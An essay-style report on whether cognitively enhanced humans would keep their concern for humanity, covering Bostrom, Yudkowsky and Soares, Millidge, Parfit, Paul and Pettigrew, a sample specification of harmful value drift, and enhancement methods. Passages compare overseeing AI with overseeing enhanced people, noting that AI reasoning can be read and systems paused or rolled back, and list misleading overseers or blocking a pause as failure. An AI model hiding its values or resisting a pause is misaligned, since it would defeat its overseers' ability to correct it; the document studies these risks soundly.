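# Value drift in cognitively enhanced humans and whether their goals toward humanity can be verified in advance

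## The proposal to make selected people far more intelligent

Human intelligence amplification means raising people's ability to solve problems well above the level they would otherwise reach, whether by changing their genes, altering their brains or running their minds on a computer. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) want to use it to make trustworthy people more able than any living scientist, then have them work on problems that today's researchers cannot solve. Nobody has yet enhanced anyone to that degree. If the means existed, some panel would have to decide whether to enhance each candidate, and on what evidence.

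A candidate's good character today is only part of what the panel needs to know. The panel also needs to know about the person's concern for humanity, meaning a lasting motive to protect people in general, including strangers and people much less able than oneself. After enhancement, nearly everyone alive would be much less able than the candidate. The panel has to judge this before the enhanced person exists, so all its evidence is indirect.

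### Borrowing motives instead of designing them

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the underlying idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about minds that far outperform the best humans in almost every field. He lists four methods for making sure that such a mind has acceptable motives, and the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 14* summarise them. Engineers could write human values into the system directly, give it goals so modest that it wants to interfere with very little, or give it a procedure for working out what humans would want on reflection. They could also start with a creature whose motives are already acceptable and make it smarter. Bostrom calls this last method augmentation, and it doesn't require anyone to write down what acceptable motives are.

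In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), the legal philosopher John Danaher reviewed the four methods and thought that augmentation "leaves a lot to be desired". One of his worries is that repeated enhancement could exaggerate a person's existing flaws. Augmenting a Florence Nightingale might be wonderful, but augmenting a Hitler might be a nightmare. Careful selection partly addresses this. It does much less about his other worry, that the process might corrupt someone who was benevolent. Danaher imagines an extremely rational person who becomes an anti-natalist (someone who thinks it wrong to bring new people into existence) and decides that the end of the human race would be the morally best outcome. No interview would have caught this, because the candidate did not hold that view at the time. Danaher presents this as a possibility and does not estimate its probability.

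One reader of the *Superintelligence 14* notes worried that enlarging a mind might dramatically change a person's character, as brain injuries can. Such injuries show that values depend on brain tissue, but they are weaker evidence about careful additions to a healthy brain, which nobody has tried on this scale.

### The "pre-aligned" claim and its three conditions

While Bostrom was surveying options, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has worked for two decades on AI alignment (building AI whose goals are compatible with human survival and welfare), recommends this one. In 2023 he publicly argued for halting large AI training runs and working on human enhancement, which he considered a long shot with some chance of going right. He and Nate Soares make the case more fully in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

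Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment looks solvable in principle, but that people at today's level of intelligence cannot reliably tell a real solution from an attractive wrong one. They compare researchers to alchemists, who were sure they were close to turning lead into gold. Knowing how to do it should feel different from merely believing that you know how, but the alchemists could not feel the difference. In most sciences, experiments eventually correct such mistakes, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect the first serious mistake with a superintelligent machine to kill everyone. They also don't think researchers can delegate the job to an AI, because an AI able to solve the problem would already be clever enough to be dangerous, and nobody could check its answer.

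Proponents therefore look to better human judgement. Einstein worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before anyone could compare clocks in orbit with clocks on the ground. People "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising, and might stop putting faith in ideas that do not work. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on intelligence amplification, makes a similar argument in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025; HIA stands for human intelligence amplification). When a task allows only one attempt, he argues, nobody can learn by failing at it, so people need good ideas beforehand, and more brainpower supplies them.

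The proposal would be reckless if the enhanced people stopped caring about everyone else, but Yudkowsky and Soares say that humans "come 'pre-aligned' in a way that AIs don't". The smartest people alive have the same basic prosocial motives as other people, and modestly enhanced people would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions. They would also need only enough extra ability to work out how to build a trustworthy superintelligence, and would not have to keep their own minds intact while becoming one.

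Yudkowsky and Soares do concede a "human alignment problem in the weak sense". Any group that acts on behalf of others has interests of its own, and that matters far more when the group's task is to create superintelligence. They expect this problem to be tractable on three conditions, all of which must hold:

1. The people "start out visibly altruistic and charitable".
2. Their intelligence rises "only slowly".
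3. They "work in a well-designed institution with well-designed incentives".

The three conditions address a narrower question than the panel's. Yudkowsky and Soares propose them as a remedy for bad incentives and poor coordination among people whose values are basically sound, not for value drift, which is a change in what a person ultimately cares about rather than in their factual beliefs. They think large drift is unlikely because the change to the brain would be modest. If they are wrong, the conditions would have to guard against a problem they were not designed for. Yudkowsky and Soares also don't specify how altruistic the people should be, how slowly to proceed, or what sort of institution is needed. They cite no study, so their "we expect" is a judgement. They add that it is "entirely reasonable" to worry about a power grab.

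The first condition assumes that observers can recognise altruism. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, an appeal for collaborators on the same website, makes the cautious claim that humans "seem to have a chance" of telling people who are actually kind from people who are somewhat sociopathic. This claim concerns people as they are now, and their kindness might not last through a large change in them.

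Benson-Tilsen, who favours enhancement, doubts that a panel could choose the recipients. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026) he calls restricted access "largely infeasible" and ethically fraught, because withholding such a technology from most people would cause a great deal of justified conflict. He does not say that the inventors of a method must share it immediately, so a panel might choose the first recipients and lose control later. If so, the choice of those first people matters more, because they would be at work before anyone else could match them.

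### How large a gain

Benson-Tilsen calls enhancement "strong" when it adds something like 30 or 50 IQ points, enough to make an average person a genius or a genius world-class. IQ scales have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (SD, the usual measure of spread) of 15 points, so this gain is roughly 2 to 3.3 SD. In this report, strong enhancement means a gain of that size or more, up to or beyond the level of the most able people who have ever lived.

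His earlier essay, *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), sets a target level instead of a gain. The target is many people 7 SD above the mean, which would be an IQ of 205. If ability follows the normal curve that far out, about one person in a billion reaches 6 SD, or about eight people in a world of eight billion. About one in a trillion reaches 7 SD, so we would expect to find one such person only in a population about 125 times the size of today's. A 50-point gain would bring a candidate who starts at 145 close to the target, at 195 or 6.3 SD. The same curve predicts that about one person now alive reaches that level.

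These numbers measure little besides rarity. An IQ score ranks a person against a reference sample, and no sample contains people at 7 SD, so nobody knows what such a person would be like or what they would want. Benson-Tilsen himself writes that "we don't understand the tails of cognitive performance". Yudkowsky and Soares's "one or two steps" beyond Einstein is even vaguer, because nobody has defined a step.

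*FAQ why not develop weak human intelligence amplification* argues against settling for a gain of ten IQ points because returns increase with intelligence, so a large gain is worth much more than several small ones, and because the weak methods do not seem much easier to develop. Benson-Tilsen would stop at 7 SD because changing the process that creates human beings carries many risks, and going further would add to them needlessly. For the panel, these two considerations conflict, because the gains that make the project worthwhile also make the candidate least like any human being whose behaviour anyone has observed.

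Benson-Tilsen defines intelligence as any ability to solve problems that depend on thinking. He includes political charisma and empathy along with mathematics, but leaves out kindness. An enhanced person could therefore become much better at reading and persuading people without wishing them any more good than before. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit for gene editing in adult brains is a gain of 2 to 3 standard deviations, and he thinks the method that will work is changing the genome before birth. Yudkowsky and Soares's first condition, that people "start out visibly altruistic", can be applied to adults with a track record but not to embryos, and most of the very large gains people discuss would go to those changed before birth.

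### The case that people are harder to align than machines

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, rejects the "pre-aligned" claim in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025), arguing that enhanced humans would pose the same alignment problem as AI, but in a harder form. Humans have selfish drives for power and status, some are very capable schemers, and great power or wealth tends to corrupt them. Their minds are also much harder to inspect and correct. Developers can read an AI's written reasoning, pause the system, restore an earlier version, and run copies of it through different tests, none of which is possible with a living brain. Scanners can pick up an occasional word or image from brain activity, but they are far from being able to detect a plot, and people always know when they are being scanned. Aligning one AI also aligns every copy of it, whereas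 each enhanced person would have to be aligned separately.

Millidge also denies that humans have special access to human values. He thinks the morals people most want to preserve are largely cultural. People pass them on through language, and language models learn them too. These morals have also changed over time, and most past societies would see present-day values as a decline. He sees no reason why the values of enhanced people would not change again in ways that today's people would reject.

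Only some of Millidge's argument applies to a panel choosing among known adults. He is writing about engineering millions of children (about ten million a year, if investors spent on it what they now spend on data centres), with IQs that might reach the 300s. Part of his case is that nobody understands how genes produce character, which matters less for a fifty-year-old candidate whose character can already be observed. His historical argument is also weaker than it appears. Values shifted over the centuries largely because new generations learned different ones, which is little evidence of how far one adult's values move in a lifetime. His points about control, though, apply to every enhanced human with a biological brain, because such a person can't be paused or copied. That could be possible with a brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular person's brain detailed enough to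 think and act as that person would, but Benson-Tilsen rates the danger of value drift much higher for emulation than for the other methods.

The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a kind human starts out close to the values one wants, while an AI may start nowhere near them. Millidge doubts that humans start so close, because of those selfish drives, but most of his argument is about steering values afterwards. A kind person could start with good values and still be hard to steer, in which case the disagreement depends on how much enhancement changes a person's values. If it changes them very little, good initial values matter more than good tools for steering. That is much less clear for an enhancement of several standard deviations, and Yudkowsky and Soares limit their own reassurance to "modestly smarter humans".

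*Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, an essay on enhancement through brain implants, takes a position between them. It argues that people can observe and guide their own minds, so the values of someone whose self-understanding grew along with their intelligence might drift less than those of ordinary people. However, the essay offers no implant design known to preserve self-understanding. It proposes selecting people by their careers, interviews with their friends and signs of empathy, but concedes that one is "still trusting someone to be Good". A reader commenting on *How to make superbabies* pointed out that humans often deny moral standing to animals because those animals are less intelligent, and that enhanced people might reason the same way about ordinary people.

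Another objection is that enhancement would take too long. Millidge expects genetic enhancement to need at least 40 to 50 years, while *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, November 2026) predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows it down. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this objection. They call enhancement "not a plan for how not to die in 2028 or 2032" and would halt frontier AI development first.

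### Knowing beforehand and checking along the way

The panel can look for two kinds of assurance. Advance verification is evidence, gathered before enhancement, that justifies confidence in a person's values afterwards. Monitoring is repeated checking during and after enhancement, meant to catch drift early enough to act. The most important kind is harmful drift, a change that leaves a person willing to sacrifice other people's lives, freedom or basic interests where they would earlier have refused.

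Suppose a candidate has spent twenty years running clinics for strangers at real personal sacrifice. Her record is good evidence of her present character, but verifying her goals in advance also requires evidence that her motives will survive a gain of 50 IQ points. Neither her record nor better tests of her present character would provide that. It has to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of what the procedure does to a brain, or of how values vary with intelligence among people who haven't been enhanced.

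Monitoring does not need the premise, because the examiners assess the person she has become. But their tests must still work on someone who may by then understand the tests better than the examiners do, and finding harmful drift is of little use if nobody can stop her. This is why the three conditions include slow enhancement. If enhancement pauses after each small gain, as in the staged checks Bostrom sketched for brain emulations, the panel can make a series of smaller predictions instead of one very large one, and refuse the next step if it dislikes what it finds.

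Either way, the panel needs a full set of measurements taken before any enhancement as a baseline for all later ones. It can't collect this baseline once the first enhancement has taken effect, because the only person who remembers firsthand what the candidate used to care about is the candidate, whose values are then in question.

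## What would count as a harmful change of values

With a baseline, the panel can see that a person has changed, but it still has to decide which changes matter. Someone who kept every opinion after gaining 50 IQ points would have benefited little from the gain. The panel therefore needs to decide beforehand which changes it will accept, which it will investigate, and which would make it stop.

The panel also has no stored list of values to inspect. *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, a comment in an online discussion of human values, points out that nobody has values "written in Fortran" (a programming language) inside their skull. Anyone who describes a person's values has to infer them and decide, for example, what to do when the person says different things at different times. If the panel makes these decisions only after enhancement, it may pick whichever interpretation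 makes the result look good.

### Three changes that look alike

Before enhancement, the candidate who has spent twenty years running clinics for strangers might campaign for the government to fund rural clinics instead of a university hospital programme that costs the same. The clinics would save 100 elderly farmers, who would each live another 10 years. The hospital programme would save 30 younger patients, who would each live another 60. She prefers the clinics because she counts lives. A year after enhancement, she might campaign for the hospital programme instead.

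Perhaps her factual beliefs have changed. She has gone through the medical records and found that 80 of the farmers would have got treatment elsewhere, so the clinics would save only 20 extra people. She still judges by the number of lives saved, and 20 is fewer than 30. This is not value drift, because she ultimately cares about the same thing.

Or perhaps she accepts the original figures but now reaches a different verdict from them. She used to count lives and now counts years of life, which favours the hospital by 1,800 to 1,000. This is value drift, but plenty of kind people already count years, and the panel might accept the change.

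The worst possibility is a change in whose interests count. An enhanced person might accept the same figures as before and still count lives, but give a farmer a fifth of the weight of a hospital patient because many of the patients are scientists, whom she finds more interesting. A hundred farmers would then count as much as 20 patients. If the farmers' weight fell to zero, she would have no reason of her own not to harm them, however severely.

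From outside, all three look like the same campaign, and the first and third even produce the same sum, 20 against 30. To separate them, the panel can fix the facts and vary one thing at a time. It first asks her to assume that the clinics would save 100 people. If only her beliefs have changed, she goes back to the clinics. If she doesn't, the panel asks her to assume that every patient has the same number of years to live. Someone who counts years of life would then go back to the clinics. If she still prefers the hospital, the panel swaps the patients, so that the clinics treat the scientists and the hospital treats the farmers. If she then switches to the clinics, her verdict depended on who the patients are. The test works only if she answers honestly, and whether she does is a separate problem.

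The distinction is useful, but a new factual belief can do as much damage as a change of values. If she comes to believe that farmers hardly suffer, or that ordinary people cannot understand their own interests, she might treat them as badly as if she had stopped caring about them. Someone who was always willing to sacrifice one person to save a million would do so once she believed a million people were in danger. Neither case is harmful drift in the strict sense, but the panel can't ignore a change just because it is a change in factual belief.

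*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* instead defines value stability by its result. A person has stable values if she tends to carry out a "pivotal act" (a decisive intervention) that secures a long period of reflection for humanity, with as little interference in its culture as possible. This is a poor test of drift because she could pass it even if her values had changed a great deal. She could also fail it with her values unchanged, by refusing to act alone on everyone's behalf, as many panels would want her to.

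### When the enhanced person approves of the change

Suppose the panel finds that the enhanced woman's values have really changed, and she agrees. She has thought about it for months, found no mistake, and prefers the values she has now. If she were addicted or ill, the panel would have grounds for overruling her, but she is neither.

In *Later selves and moral principles*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1973) imagined a nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise to refuse even if he asks. "I regard my ideals as essential to me," he tells her. If he loses them, she is to think that he has ceased to exist. In middle age, now a cynic, he asks her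 to revoke the document.

Most people think that anyone of sound mind who has received a promise can release the person who made it. When a smoker begs for the cigarettes he once asked a friend to withhold, the friend can refuse because addiction clouds the smoker's judgement. The Russian's judgement isn't clouded, so if his wife is still bound by her promise, it must be because the man now asking is, in some sense, not the man she promised. Parfit thinks she could reasonably believe this. On what he calls the Complex View, a person's identity over time consists in bodily and psychological continuity, including links of memory, intention and character, which can be strong or weak. When these links have become weak enough, we can speak of an earlier self and a later self, much as historians divide one nation's past into Anglo-Saxon and medieval England.

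On this argument, the earlier self makes the judgement and someone else enforces it. The candidate could ask the panel to hold her to her present values, and her later change of mind would not release the panel from that commitment. But the same view weakens any promise she makes herself. Parfit notes that a person can promise to help a friend and all the friend's later selves, but a promise on behalf of one's own later selves invites the reply that "I can only bind my present self". After enhancement, she could say that somebody else promised to protect humanity. Parfit says the Complex View makes such conclusions more plausible, but he denies that it entails them.

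The Russian's wife also needs to know which kind of change her husband has undergone. If he had discovered that the transfer would ruin the peasants, his younger socialist self would have wanted her to give way, because he cared about them. But the document he signed covers only the land.

Many people seem to share the Russian's feeling that his ideals make him who he is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes research by Strohminger and Nichols, and later by Molouki and colleagues, in which people treated moral traits and personality as the most central parts of the self. The participants also saw bad or unwanted changes as more drastic than good ones. If the panel asks whether the enhanced woman is "still the same person", its answer may partly depend on whether it likes how she has changed.

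L. A. Paul's *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019) gives reasons to distrust both the earlier and the later self's judgment of a change in values. Paul calls an experience transformative when it teaches you something you could not have learned without having it, and also changes what you care about. In her example, Dracula offers to make you a vampire. Your friends who have accepted are delighted, including one who had thought that drinking blood was gross. You can't judge a vampire's life by imagining it, because you don't know what it is like or who you would be. Your friends do know, but their delight may come from desires that Dracula's bite has twisted.

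The panel has to predict what the enhanced woman will do, so not knowing what it is like to be her matters less. Paul's critics similarly argue that a choice can be reasonable even if you don't know what the experience will be like. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, everyone who looks into a mystery box has a good experience that they can't describe, so it is reasonable to look. For the first few candidates, though, the panel has no earlier users to ask, and Paul's doubt about approval given afterwards remains. *Choosing to be changed* also objects that people who choose only to discover what a new life will be like leave out morally relevant reasons. Vampires may love their lives, for example, but someone who becomes one only to find out what it is like ignores the harm to the people whose blood vampires live on.

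Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) uses an example to show why later approval is weak evidence that a change was good. Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now an extremely high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the risk disappears. Whichever child she has, she will probably love that child and be glad that she didn't have the other, so her gladness would support both choices equally. If enhancement leaves people content with whatever values they end up with, an enhanced person would approve of cruel values as readily as kind ones.

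Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, finds the same fault in Thaler and Sunstein's test for "nudges", the small changes in how a choice is presented that governments use to influence people. Under the test, a nudge is legitimate if people judge themselves better off afterwards. But a nudge into parenthood might pass only because parenthood had changed their values. Pettigrew argues that asking people both before and after doesn't repair the test. A case in his earlier book suggests why. A reader has no preference between a bleak novel and a frothy one, and will be glad to have read whichever they choose, but the bleak one will leave them miserable. The reader approves of either choice both before and after, even though the bleak novel is clearly the worse one.

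His own solution is to treat a person as a group of past, present and future selves, and to choose whatever scores highest on a weighted average of what they want:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Each U is the value one self gives to an outcome, and the weights w add up to 1. Pettigrew's character Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do this now, but knows that after he retires he will want his children to have the money. Suppose his present self gives signing 10 points and not signing 4, while his retired self gives them 2 and 12. With equal weights, not signing scores 8 and signing scores 6. If the present self has a weight of 0.7, signing scores 7.6 and not signing scores 6.4.

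Now suppose the retired Fernando cares so intensely that he gives not signing 100 points. With the same weights, not signing wins by 32.8 to 7.6, only because the later self has become more extreme. Pettigrew thinks this is the wrong result, so he gives a future self less weight the further its values are from the present ones. If the retired self's weight falls to 0.05, signing wins again, by 9.6 to 8.8.

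On this view every self's preferences count, but those of a self with very different values count for little. Pettigrew also argues that people can owe something to their past selves. In his example, a young woman called Roshni may reasonably give weight to the wishes of her grandmother, who put her own interests aside to educate her. Similarly, someone who has justly benefited from certain sacrifices by their past selves has an obligation to give those selves' preferences some weight. An enhanced woman owes her new abilities to an earlier self who accepted the risk, so she would owe that self something even if Parfit is right that the old promises no longer bind, though other considerations could outweigh it. Paul has replied that Pettigrew treats a person's own future selves like third parties, and that he assumes we can compare how strongly different selves want things. Nobody knows how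 to make that comparison when one self has 50 more IQ points than the other.

Pettigrew and Paul mostly consider what is rational or good for the person who changes, but the panel also has to consider everyone else. The earlier self is the best authority on what she was committed to, though the later self may have found reasons that nobody else has noticed, and the panel should hear them. But neither can consent on behalf of the people the change would harm. It seems right that the enhanced woman should judge changes that affect only her own life, and that other people should judge any change that would end their lives, take away their freedom or harm their basic interests.

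She might still be right, as some moral reformers were when nearly everyone disagreed with them. Whether greater intelligence makes that more likely is an empirical question. Either way, she would be free to argue for her new values, but she would need other people's agreement before acting on those values in ways that would harm them.

### Kindness without a commitment to anyone in particular

The most worrying change that a person would endorse might begin with kindness. A reader of *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* argued that a kind person with no specific commitment to existing humans could easily arrive at some form of utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize well-being. She starts out wanting others to do well and, on reflection, concludes that well-being is what matters, wherever it occurs. She then notices that the matter and energy that support people alive today could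 support a larger number of happier beings. The reader thinks that nearly every kind of utilitarianism would endorse using existing people's atoms for something else. Each step toward that conclusion would have looked like an improvement in her kindness.

The essay's author replied that a mind whose kindness had grown along with its power would probably not kill people for their atoms, because killing "isn't particularly kind to most people". In the author's view, a mind devoted to "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, would kill them.

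The reply describes kindness convincingly. Kindness is normally directed at particular people, and someone who killed her neighbours to make room for happier ones would not be kind to the neighbours. But the reader worries that a kind person might become someone who cares about well-being in general, and the author does not explain what would prevent this. Replacing people also does not require killing them. Danaher's imaginary anti-natalist could work towards human extinction by discouraging births while being gentle with everyone already alive.

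Ben Davies (2016), in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, describes a kind of attachment that would stop someone from replacing humanity with better people. He draws on the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who thought we have reason to keep a valuable thing even when we could destroy it and make a better one. Davies applies this to relationships: people don't give up their friends when offered funnier ones, and anyone who did would not have understood friendship. A person who felt this way about humanity would want existing people to survive and do well, and would not accept better people as a substitute.

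Enhancement might weaken attachments of this kind. Davies cites the philosopher Nicholas Agar's prediction that if only one member of a couple becomes radically more intelligent, their relationship will come to resemble that between an adult and a child. Davies thinks Agar is too pessimistic but agrees that existing relationships would be in danger. Most adults protect children devotedly, but they also decide where children live and don't let them vote. An enhanced person who cared about humanity as a parent cares about a child might protect people's lives while taking away much of their freedom.

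When selecting candidates, the reader who raised the worry about kindness would look for people who have kept promises that required sacrifice. The same reader compared the problem to staying committed to a partner, but noted that the comparison is imperfect. Partners often change together, whereas the enhanced person changes alone and must keep caring about people who can no longer be her intellectual partners.

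### Small differences and great power

A small drift in values could do great harm if human value is fragile, as Yudkowsky has long held. He argues that if a very powerful AI pursued goals that left out one part of what people care about, the future could be worthless. If the goals left out boredom, for example, the future might consist of one perfect experience repeated for ever. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this argument and asks why the same reasoning should not apply to differences between humans.

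Two people's values usually agree about familiar cases, because both people formed their values by thinking about such cases. Whichever moral theory they hold, they think stealing from the poor is wrong and giving to charity is good. Someone with enormous power can choose from a far wider range of possible worlds, and the two sets of values may disagree about the very strange ones. The best world according to one set may be no better than a random world according to the other. Some of Carlsmith's friends, for example, would accept the repeated perfect experience. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, also have a great deal in common with negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and the negative utilitarians would leave it empty.

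The harm done by a difference in values can depend on how much power a person has. Suppose a society can divide 100 units of effort between health and freedom, and currently gives each 50. Most people think both are essential, so they score a society by the square root of the product of health and freedom. The enhanced woman thinks more of one can make up for less of the other, and she values health slightly more, so her score is 0.51 times health plus 0.49 times freedom. Both scores are now 50. If she can move only five units, she moves them to health, which raises her score to 50.1 and lowers everyone else's to 49.7, a change hardly anyone would notice. With the power to move everything, she puts all 100 units into health. Her score rises to 51, and everyone else's falls to zero.

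The result depends on her willingness to trade freedom away without limit. If she also thought some of each was essential, she would stop near an even split however much power she had. Carlsmith raises a similar possibility when he asks whether people's selfish aims might "saturate", so that beyond some point they want little more for themselves. He also considers whether humans would reach much the same values if they reflected long enough, and calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

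The argument becomes absurd at its limit, because if every small difference in values is fatal, nobody can trust anyone else with power, or even trust the person they will be after reading a book. Carlsmith explores this view but doesn't hold it. He thinks a great many humans would do far better with the future than an AI that turned everything into paperclips, the standard example of a worthless goal. He suggests the problem is partly about the balance of power. People with different values live together tolerably well because nobody gets to be dictator, though he adds that some of those who hold power also have to be good.

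One reader objected that, by this reasoning, ordinary population growth would be bad for us because it adds people who don't share our values. Another replied that the argument concerns extreme power, whereas in ordinary life people's interests overlap and most people care about one another to some degree. The reply seems right, so the panel can't set the same limit on drift for every candidate. It could accept a change in a researcher whose work others check but reject the same change in someone who could act alone.

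### A sample specification

The panel could write three lists before enhancement begins, with help from the candidate and advice from people outside the project. The first list should not depend on the candidate's baseline values. If it did, a candidate who was already willing to sacrifice other people would not count as having drifted harmfully, even though she would be no safer.

The following acts count as failure whatever reasons she gives, and so does preparing them or getting others to do them:

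1. killing people, or hiding a danger that will kill them, for the benefit of others, including people who do not yet exist;
2. imprisoning, sterilising or drugging people without lawful authority, or seizing control of a government or an army;
3. carrying out any plan to replace existing people or phase them out, however painlessly;
4. misleading the panel about her values or abilities, or preventing it from pausing the enhancement.

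The panel disregards her reasons because she will argue better than its members and could probably make a wrong act sound right. But the rule might lead to the wrong decision in a real emergency, where one death would save a million people. She could still put her case to people with the authority to act on it.

Some changes are not failures but should delay the next step until outsiders have examined them:

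- she reaches a different verdict from her baseline when the panel holds the facts fixed;
- she gives less weight to any group of people, including those much less able than herself;
- she forms a belief that makes harming people seem harmless, such as that they hardly suffer;
- she adopts a theory that ranks possible people above living ones;
- she says that a promise no longer binds her because an earlier self made it;
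- she loses interest in people she used to love.

The panel allows all other changes. The enhanced person may adopt new factual beliefs if other people can check the evidence, and she may change her tastes, friends, work, religion or politics. Her concern may also widen to include animals or future generations, provided she keeps protecting people who are alive now.

Under these rules, the woman who now campaigns for the university hospital has done nothing wrong if she found an error in the medical records and others can confirm it. If she now counts years of life, the panel reviews the change and may well accept it, though it should be stricter if she alone decides how a country spends its health budget. If she counts a farmer as a fifth of a person, the panel should refuse the next step. She has failed if she falsifies the records to get the clinics closed, knowing that farmers will die.

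## How the method of enhancement could alter values

After a panel decides which changes it won't accept, it still has to choose how to make the candidate more intelligent, and the proposed methods act on different parts of a person. Adding connections between areas of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, might hardly affect what she wants, while a treatment that changes how she learns from reward could alter her wants without making her any more intelligent.

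Two brain regions matter most in the evidence. The ventral striatum, deep inside the brain, responds to the chemical messenger dopamine and helps people learn what is worth pursuing. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low behind the forehead, helps produce social emotions such as compassion and guilt. Nobody has traced concern for humanity to a specific place in the brain, so a panel can only ask whether an enhancement method disturbs the systems that such concern seems to depend on.

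The methods also differ in how far anyone could slow them down or undo them:

| Method | What changes | Can it go in small steps? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germline engineering | The genome of the cell that becomes a child | Only from one generation to the next | No |
| Gene editing in adults | Genes in the brain cells of a living person | Probably, a few variants at a time | Only with further edits |
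| Implants and brain-to-brain links | Electrodes carry signals between brain areas or between people | Yes, by switching on more connections | Partly: the current stops, but learning and tissue damage remain |
| Transplanted neurons | New cells join the brain | Yes, in batches | Hardly, once the cells have grown connections |
| Brain emulation | A computer simulation replaces the brain | Yes | Yes, if the operators keep an earlier copy and control of the machine |

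### Changing genes

In germline engineering, the method Benson-Tilsen favours, scientists would make a baby from a cell whose genome contains many variants associated with high IQ. They would choose the variants using a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the tiny effects of many variants. According to *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, existing scores explain more than 12 per cent of the variance in IQ, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 (the square root of 0.12). Moving a genome 10 SD up the score should therefore raise the child's expected IQ by about 3.5 SD, or roughly 50 points. This assumes that the relationship between score and IQ found among ordinary genomes still holds for a genome far outside their range.

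In 2024 the main obstacle was the cell's epigenomic state, the chemical marks that control which genes are active. An edited cell needs the right marks to develop into a healthy child, and nobody fully understood how to produce them. *HIA and X-risk part 2* notes that companies were screening embryos for disease risks by January 2026. In the discussion below that essay, Benson-Tilsen guessed that $200 million to $1 billion might make strong enhancement by this route technically possible within five or ten years. The children would then have to grow up, so the first of them would be unlikely to start work before about 2050. One reader expected the whole process to take closer to 50 years, because a lightly modified generation would have to reach adulthood in good health before anyone tried a larger change.

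With germline engineering, the panel has no adult to select, because the enhanced person is a single cell when it makes its decision. She has no record of sacrifice and no baseline values, so strictly speaking she can't undergo value drift. The panel would have to predict what values a child with an unusual brain will form, and it could influence them only through her genome and upbringing. The panel's list of outright failures would still apply to her once she grew up.

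Choosing kind parents would help, but it wouldn't guarantee kind children. Suppose psychologists could score kindness as they score IQ, and genes and upbringing together raised these children's average score 2 SD above everyone else's, with the usual spread. About one in 44 of these young geniuses would still be less kind than the average person, and nobody can shift personality nearly that much today. The parents who come forward may also be unusual. Benson-Tilsen worries that people willing to use a controversial technology on their children might tend to be overconfident, unscrupulous or eager to enlist the children in a cause.

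On the other hand, a child whose genome was changed before birth grows up with the brain she will keep, so the enhancement doesn't interrupt a settled character halfway through life. Her values form as other people's do, during a childhood among people who, with luck, love her.

Gene editing in adults would suit the panel better because it starts with someone whose character is on record. Editing tools would introduce the IQ-raising variants into brain cells. In 2024 Benson-Tilsen described delivery as difficult and warned that the tools damage DNA. He expects smaller gains than from germline engineering, partly because many of the relevant genes have already had their effect by adulthood and partly because many cells would never receive the edits. Editing only some cells also makes the effect on values hard to predict, because genetic studies measure what a variant does in people who have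 carried it in every cell since conception, not in people who acquire it in some of their cells at, say, fifty.

A gene seldom affects only one trait, which complicates both genetic methods. Geneticists measure the overlap between two traits with a genetic correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that is positive when the variants that raise one trait tend to raise the other. Large studies have found that variants linked with higher cognitive test scores tend to go with a lower risk of schizophrenia and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and a somewhat higher risk of autism. These findings are mildly reassuring about mental illness, but they are little evidence of how enhancement would affect concern for humanity, since an autistic person may care more about strangers than someone with no diagnosis does.

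Even a weak correlation could matter when the gain is large. If genes account for 70 per cent of the variation in IQ, as Benson-Tilsen assumes, one genetic SD is about 12.5 points (15 × √0.7), so a gain of 50 points is four genetic SDs. If the genetic correlation between IQ and kindness were −0.1, too weak for anyone to notice in daily life, edits that raised IQ by 50 points would lower the genetic disposition to kindness by 0.4 SD on average. A correlation of +0.1 would raise it by the same amount. Geneticists could avoid the variants that reduce kindness only if they had a genetic score for kindness, which is much harder to measure than IQ.

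Benson-Tilsen uses what he calls Algernon's law to argue that greater intelligence may have hidden disadvantages. If evolution could easily have made a change to the human brain but didn't, the change probably would have had no effect on people's chances of leaving descendants, or would have reduced them. He points out that some old disadvantages, such as the brain needing more food, no longer matter. A loss of sociability would still matter a great deal, though mostly to other people. He also worries that scientists will increase only what they can measure, and compares the result to a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control.

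### Adding wires and cells

The main implant proposal would connect distant parts of one brain to each other. Surgeons would insert millions of electrodes that both read and write signals, so that areas with few natural connections could exchange far more information. Benson-Tilsen thinks a major effect on problem-solving would probably need more than a million connections. In 2024, implants provided fewer than ten thousand, and their electrodes killed more neurons than they recorded.

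Such an implant's effect on values would depend heavily on where the wires go. Links between areas that handle mathematics or language might leave motives alone. Links that reach the reward system would let a signal that once marked only the elegance of a proof act directly on what the person finds worth pursuing. Implants look safer than most alternatives because surgeons could add connections gradually and switch them off, but switching them off will not return a brain to its earlier state after it has spent two years learning to use them.

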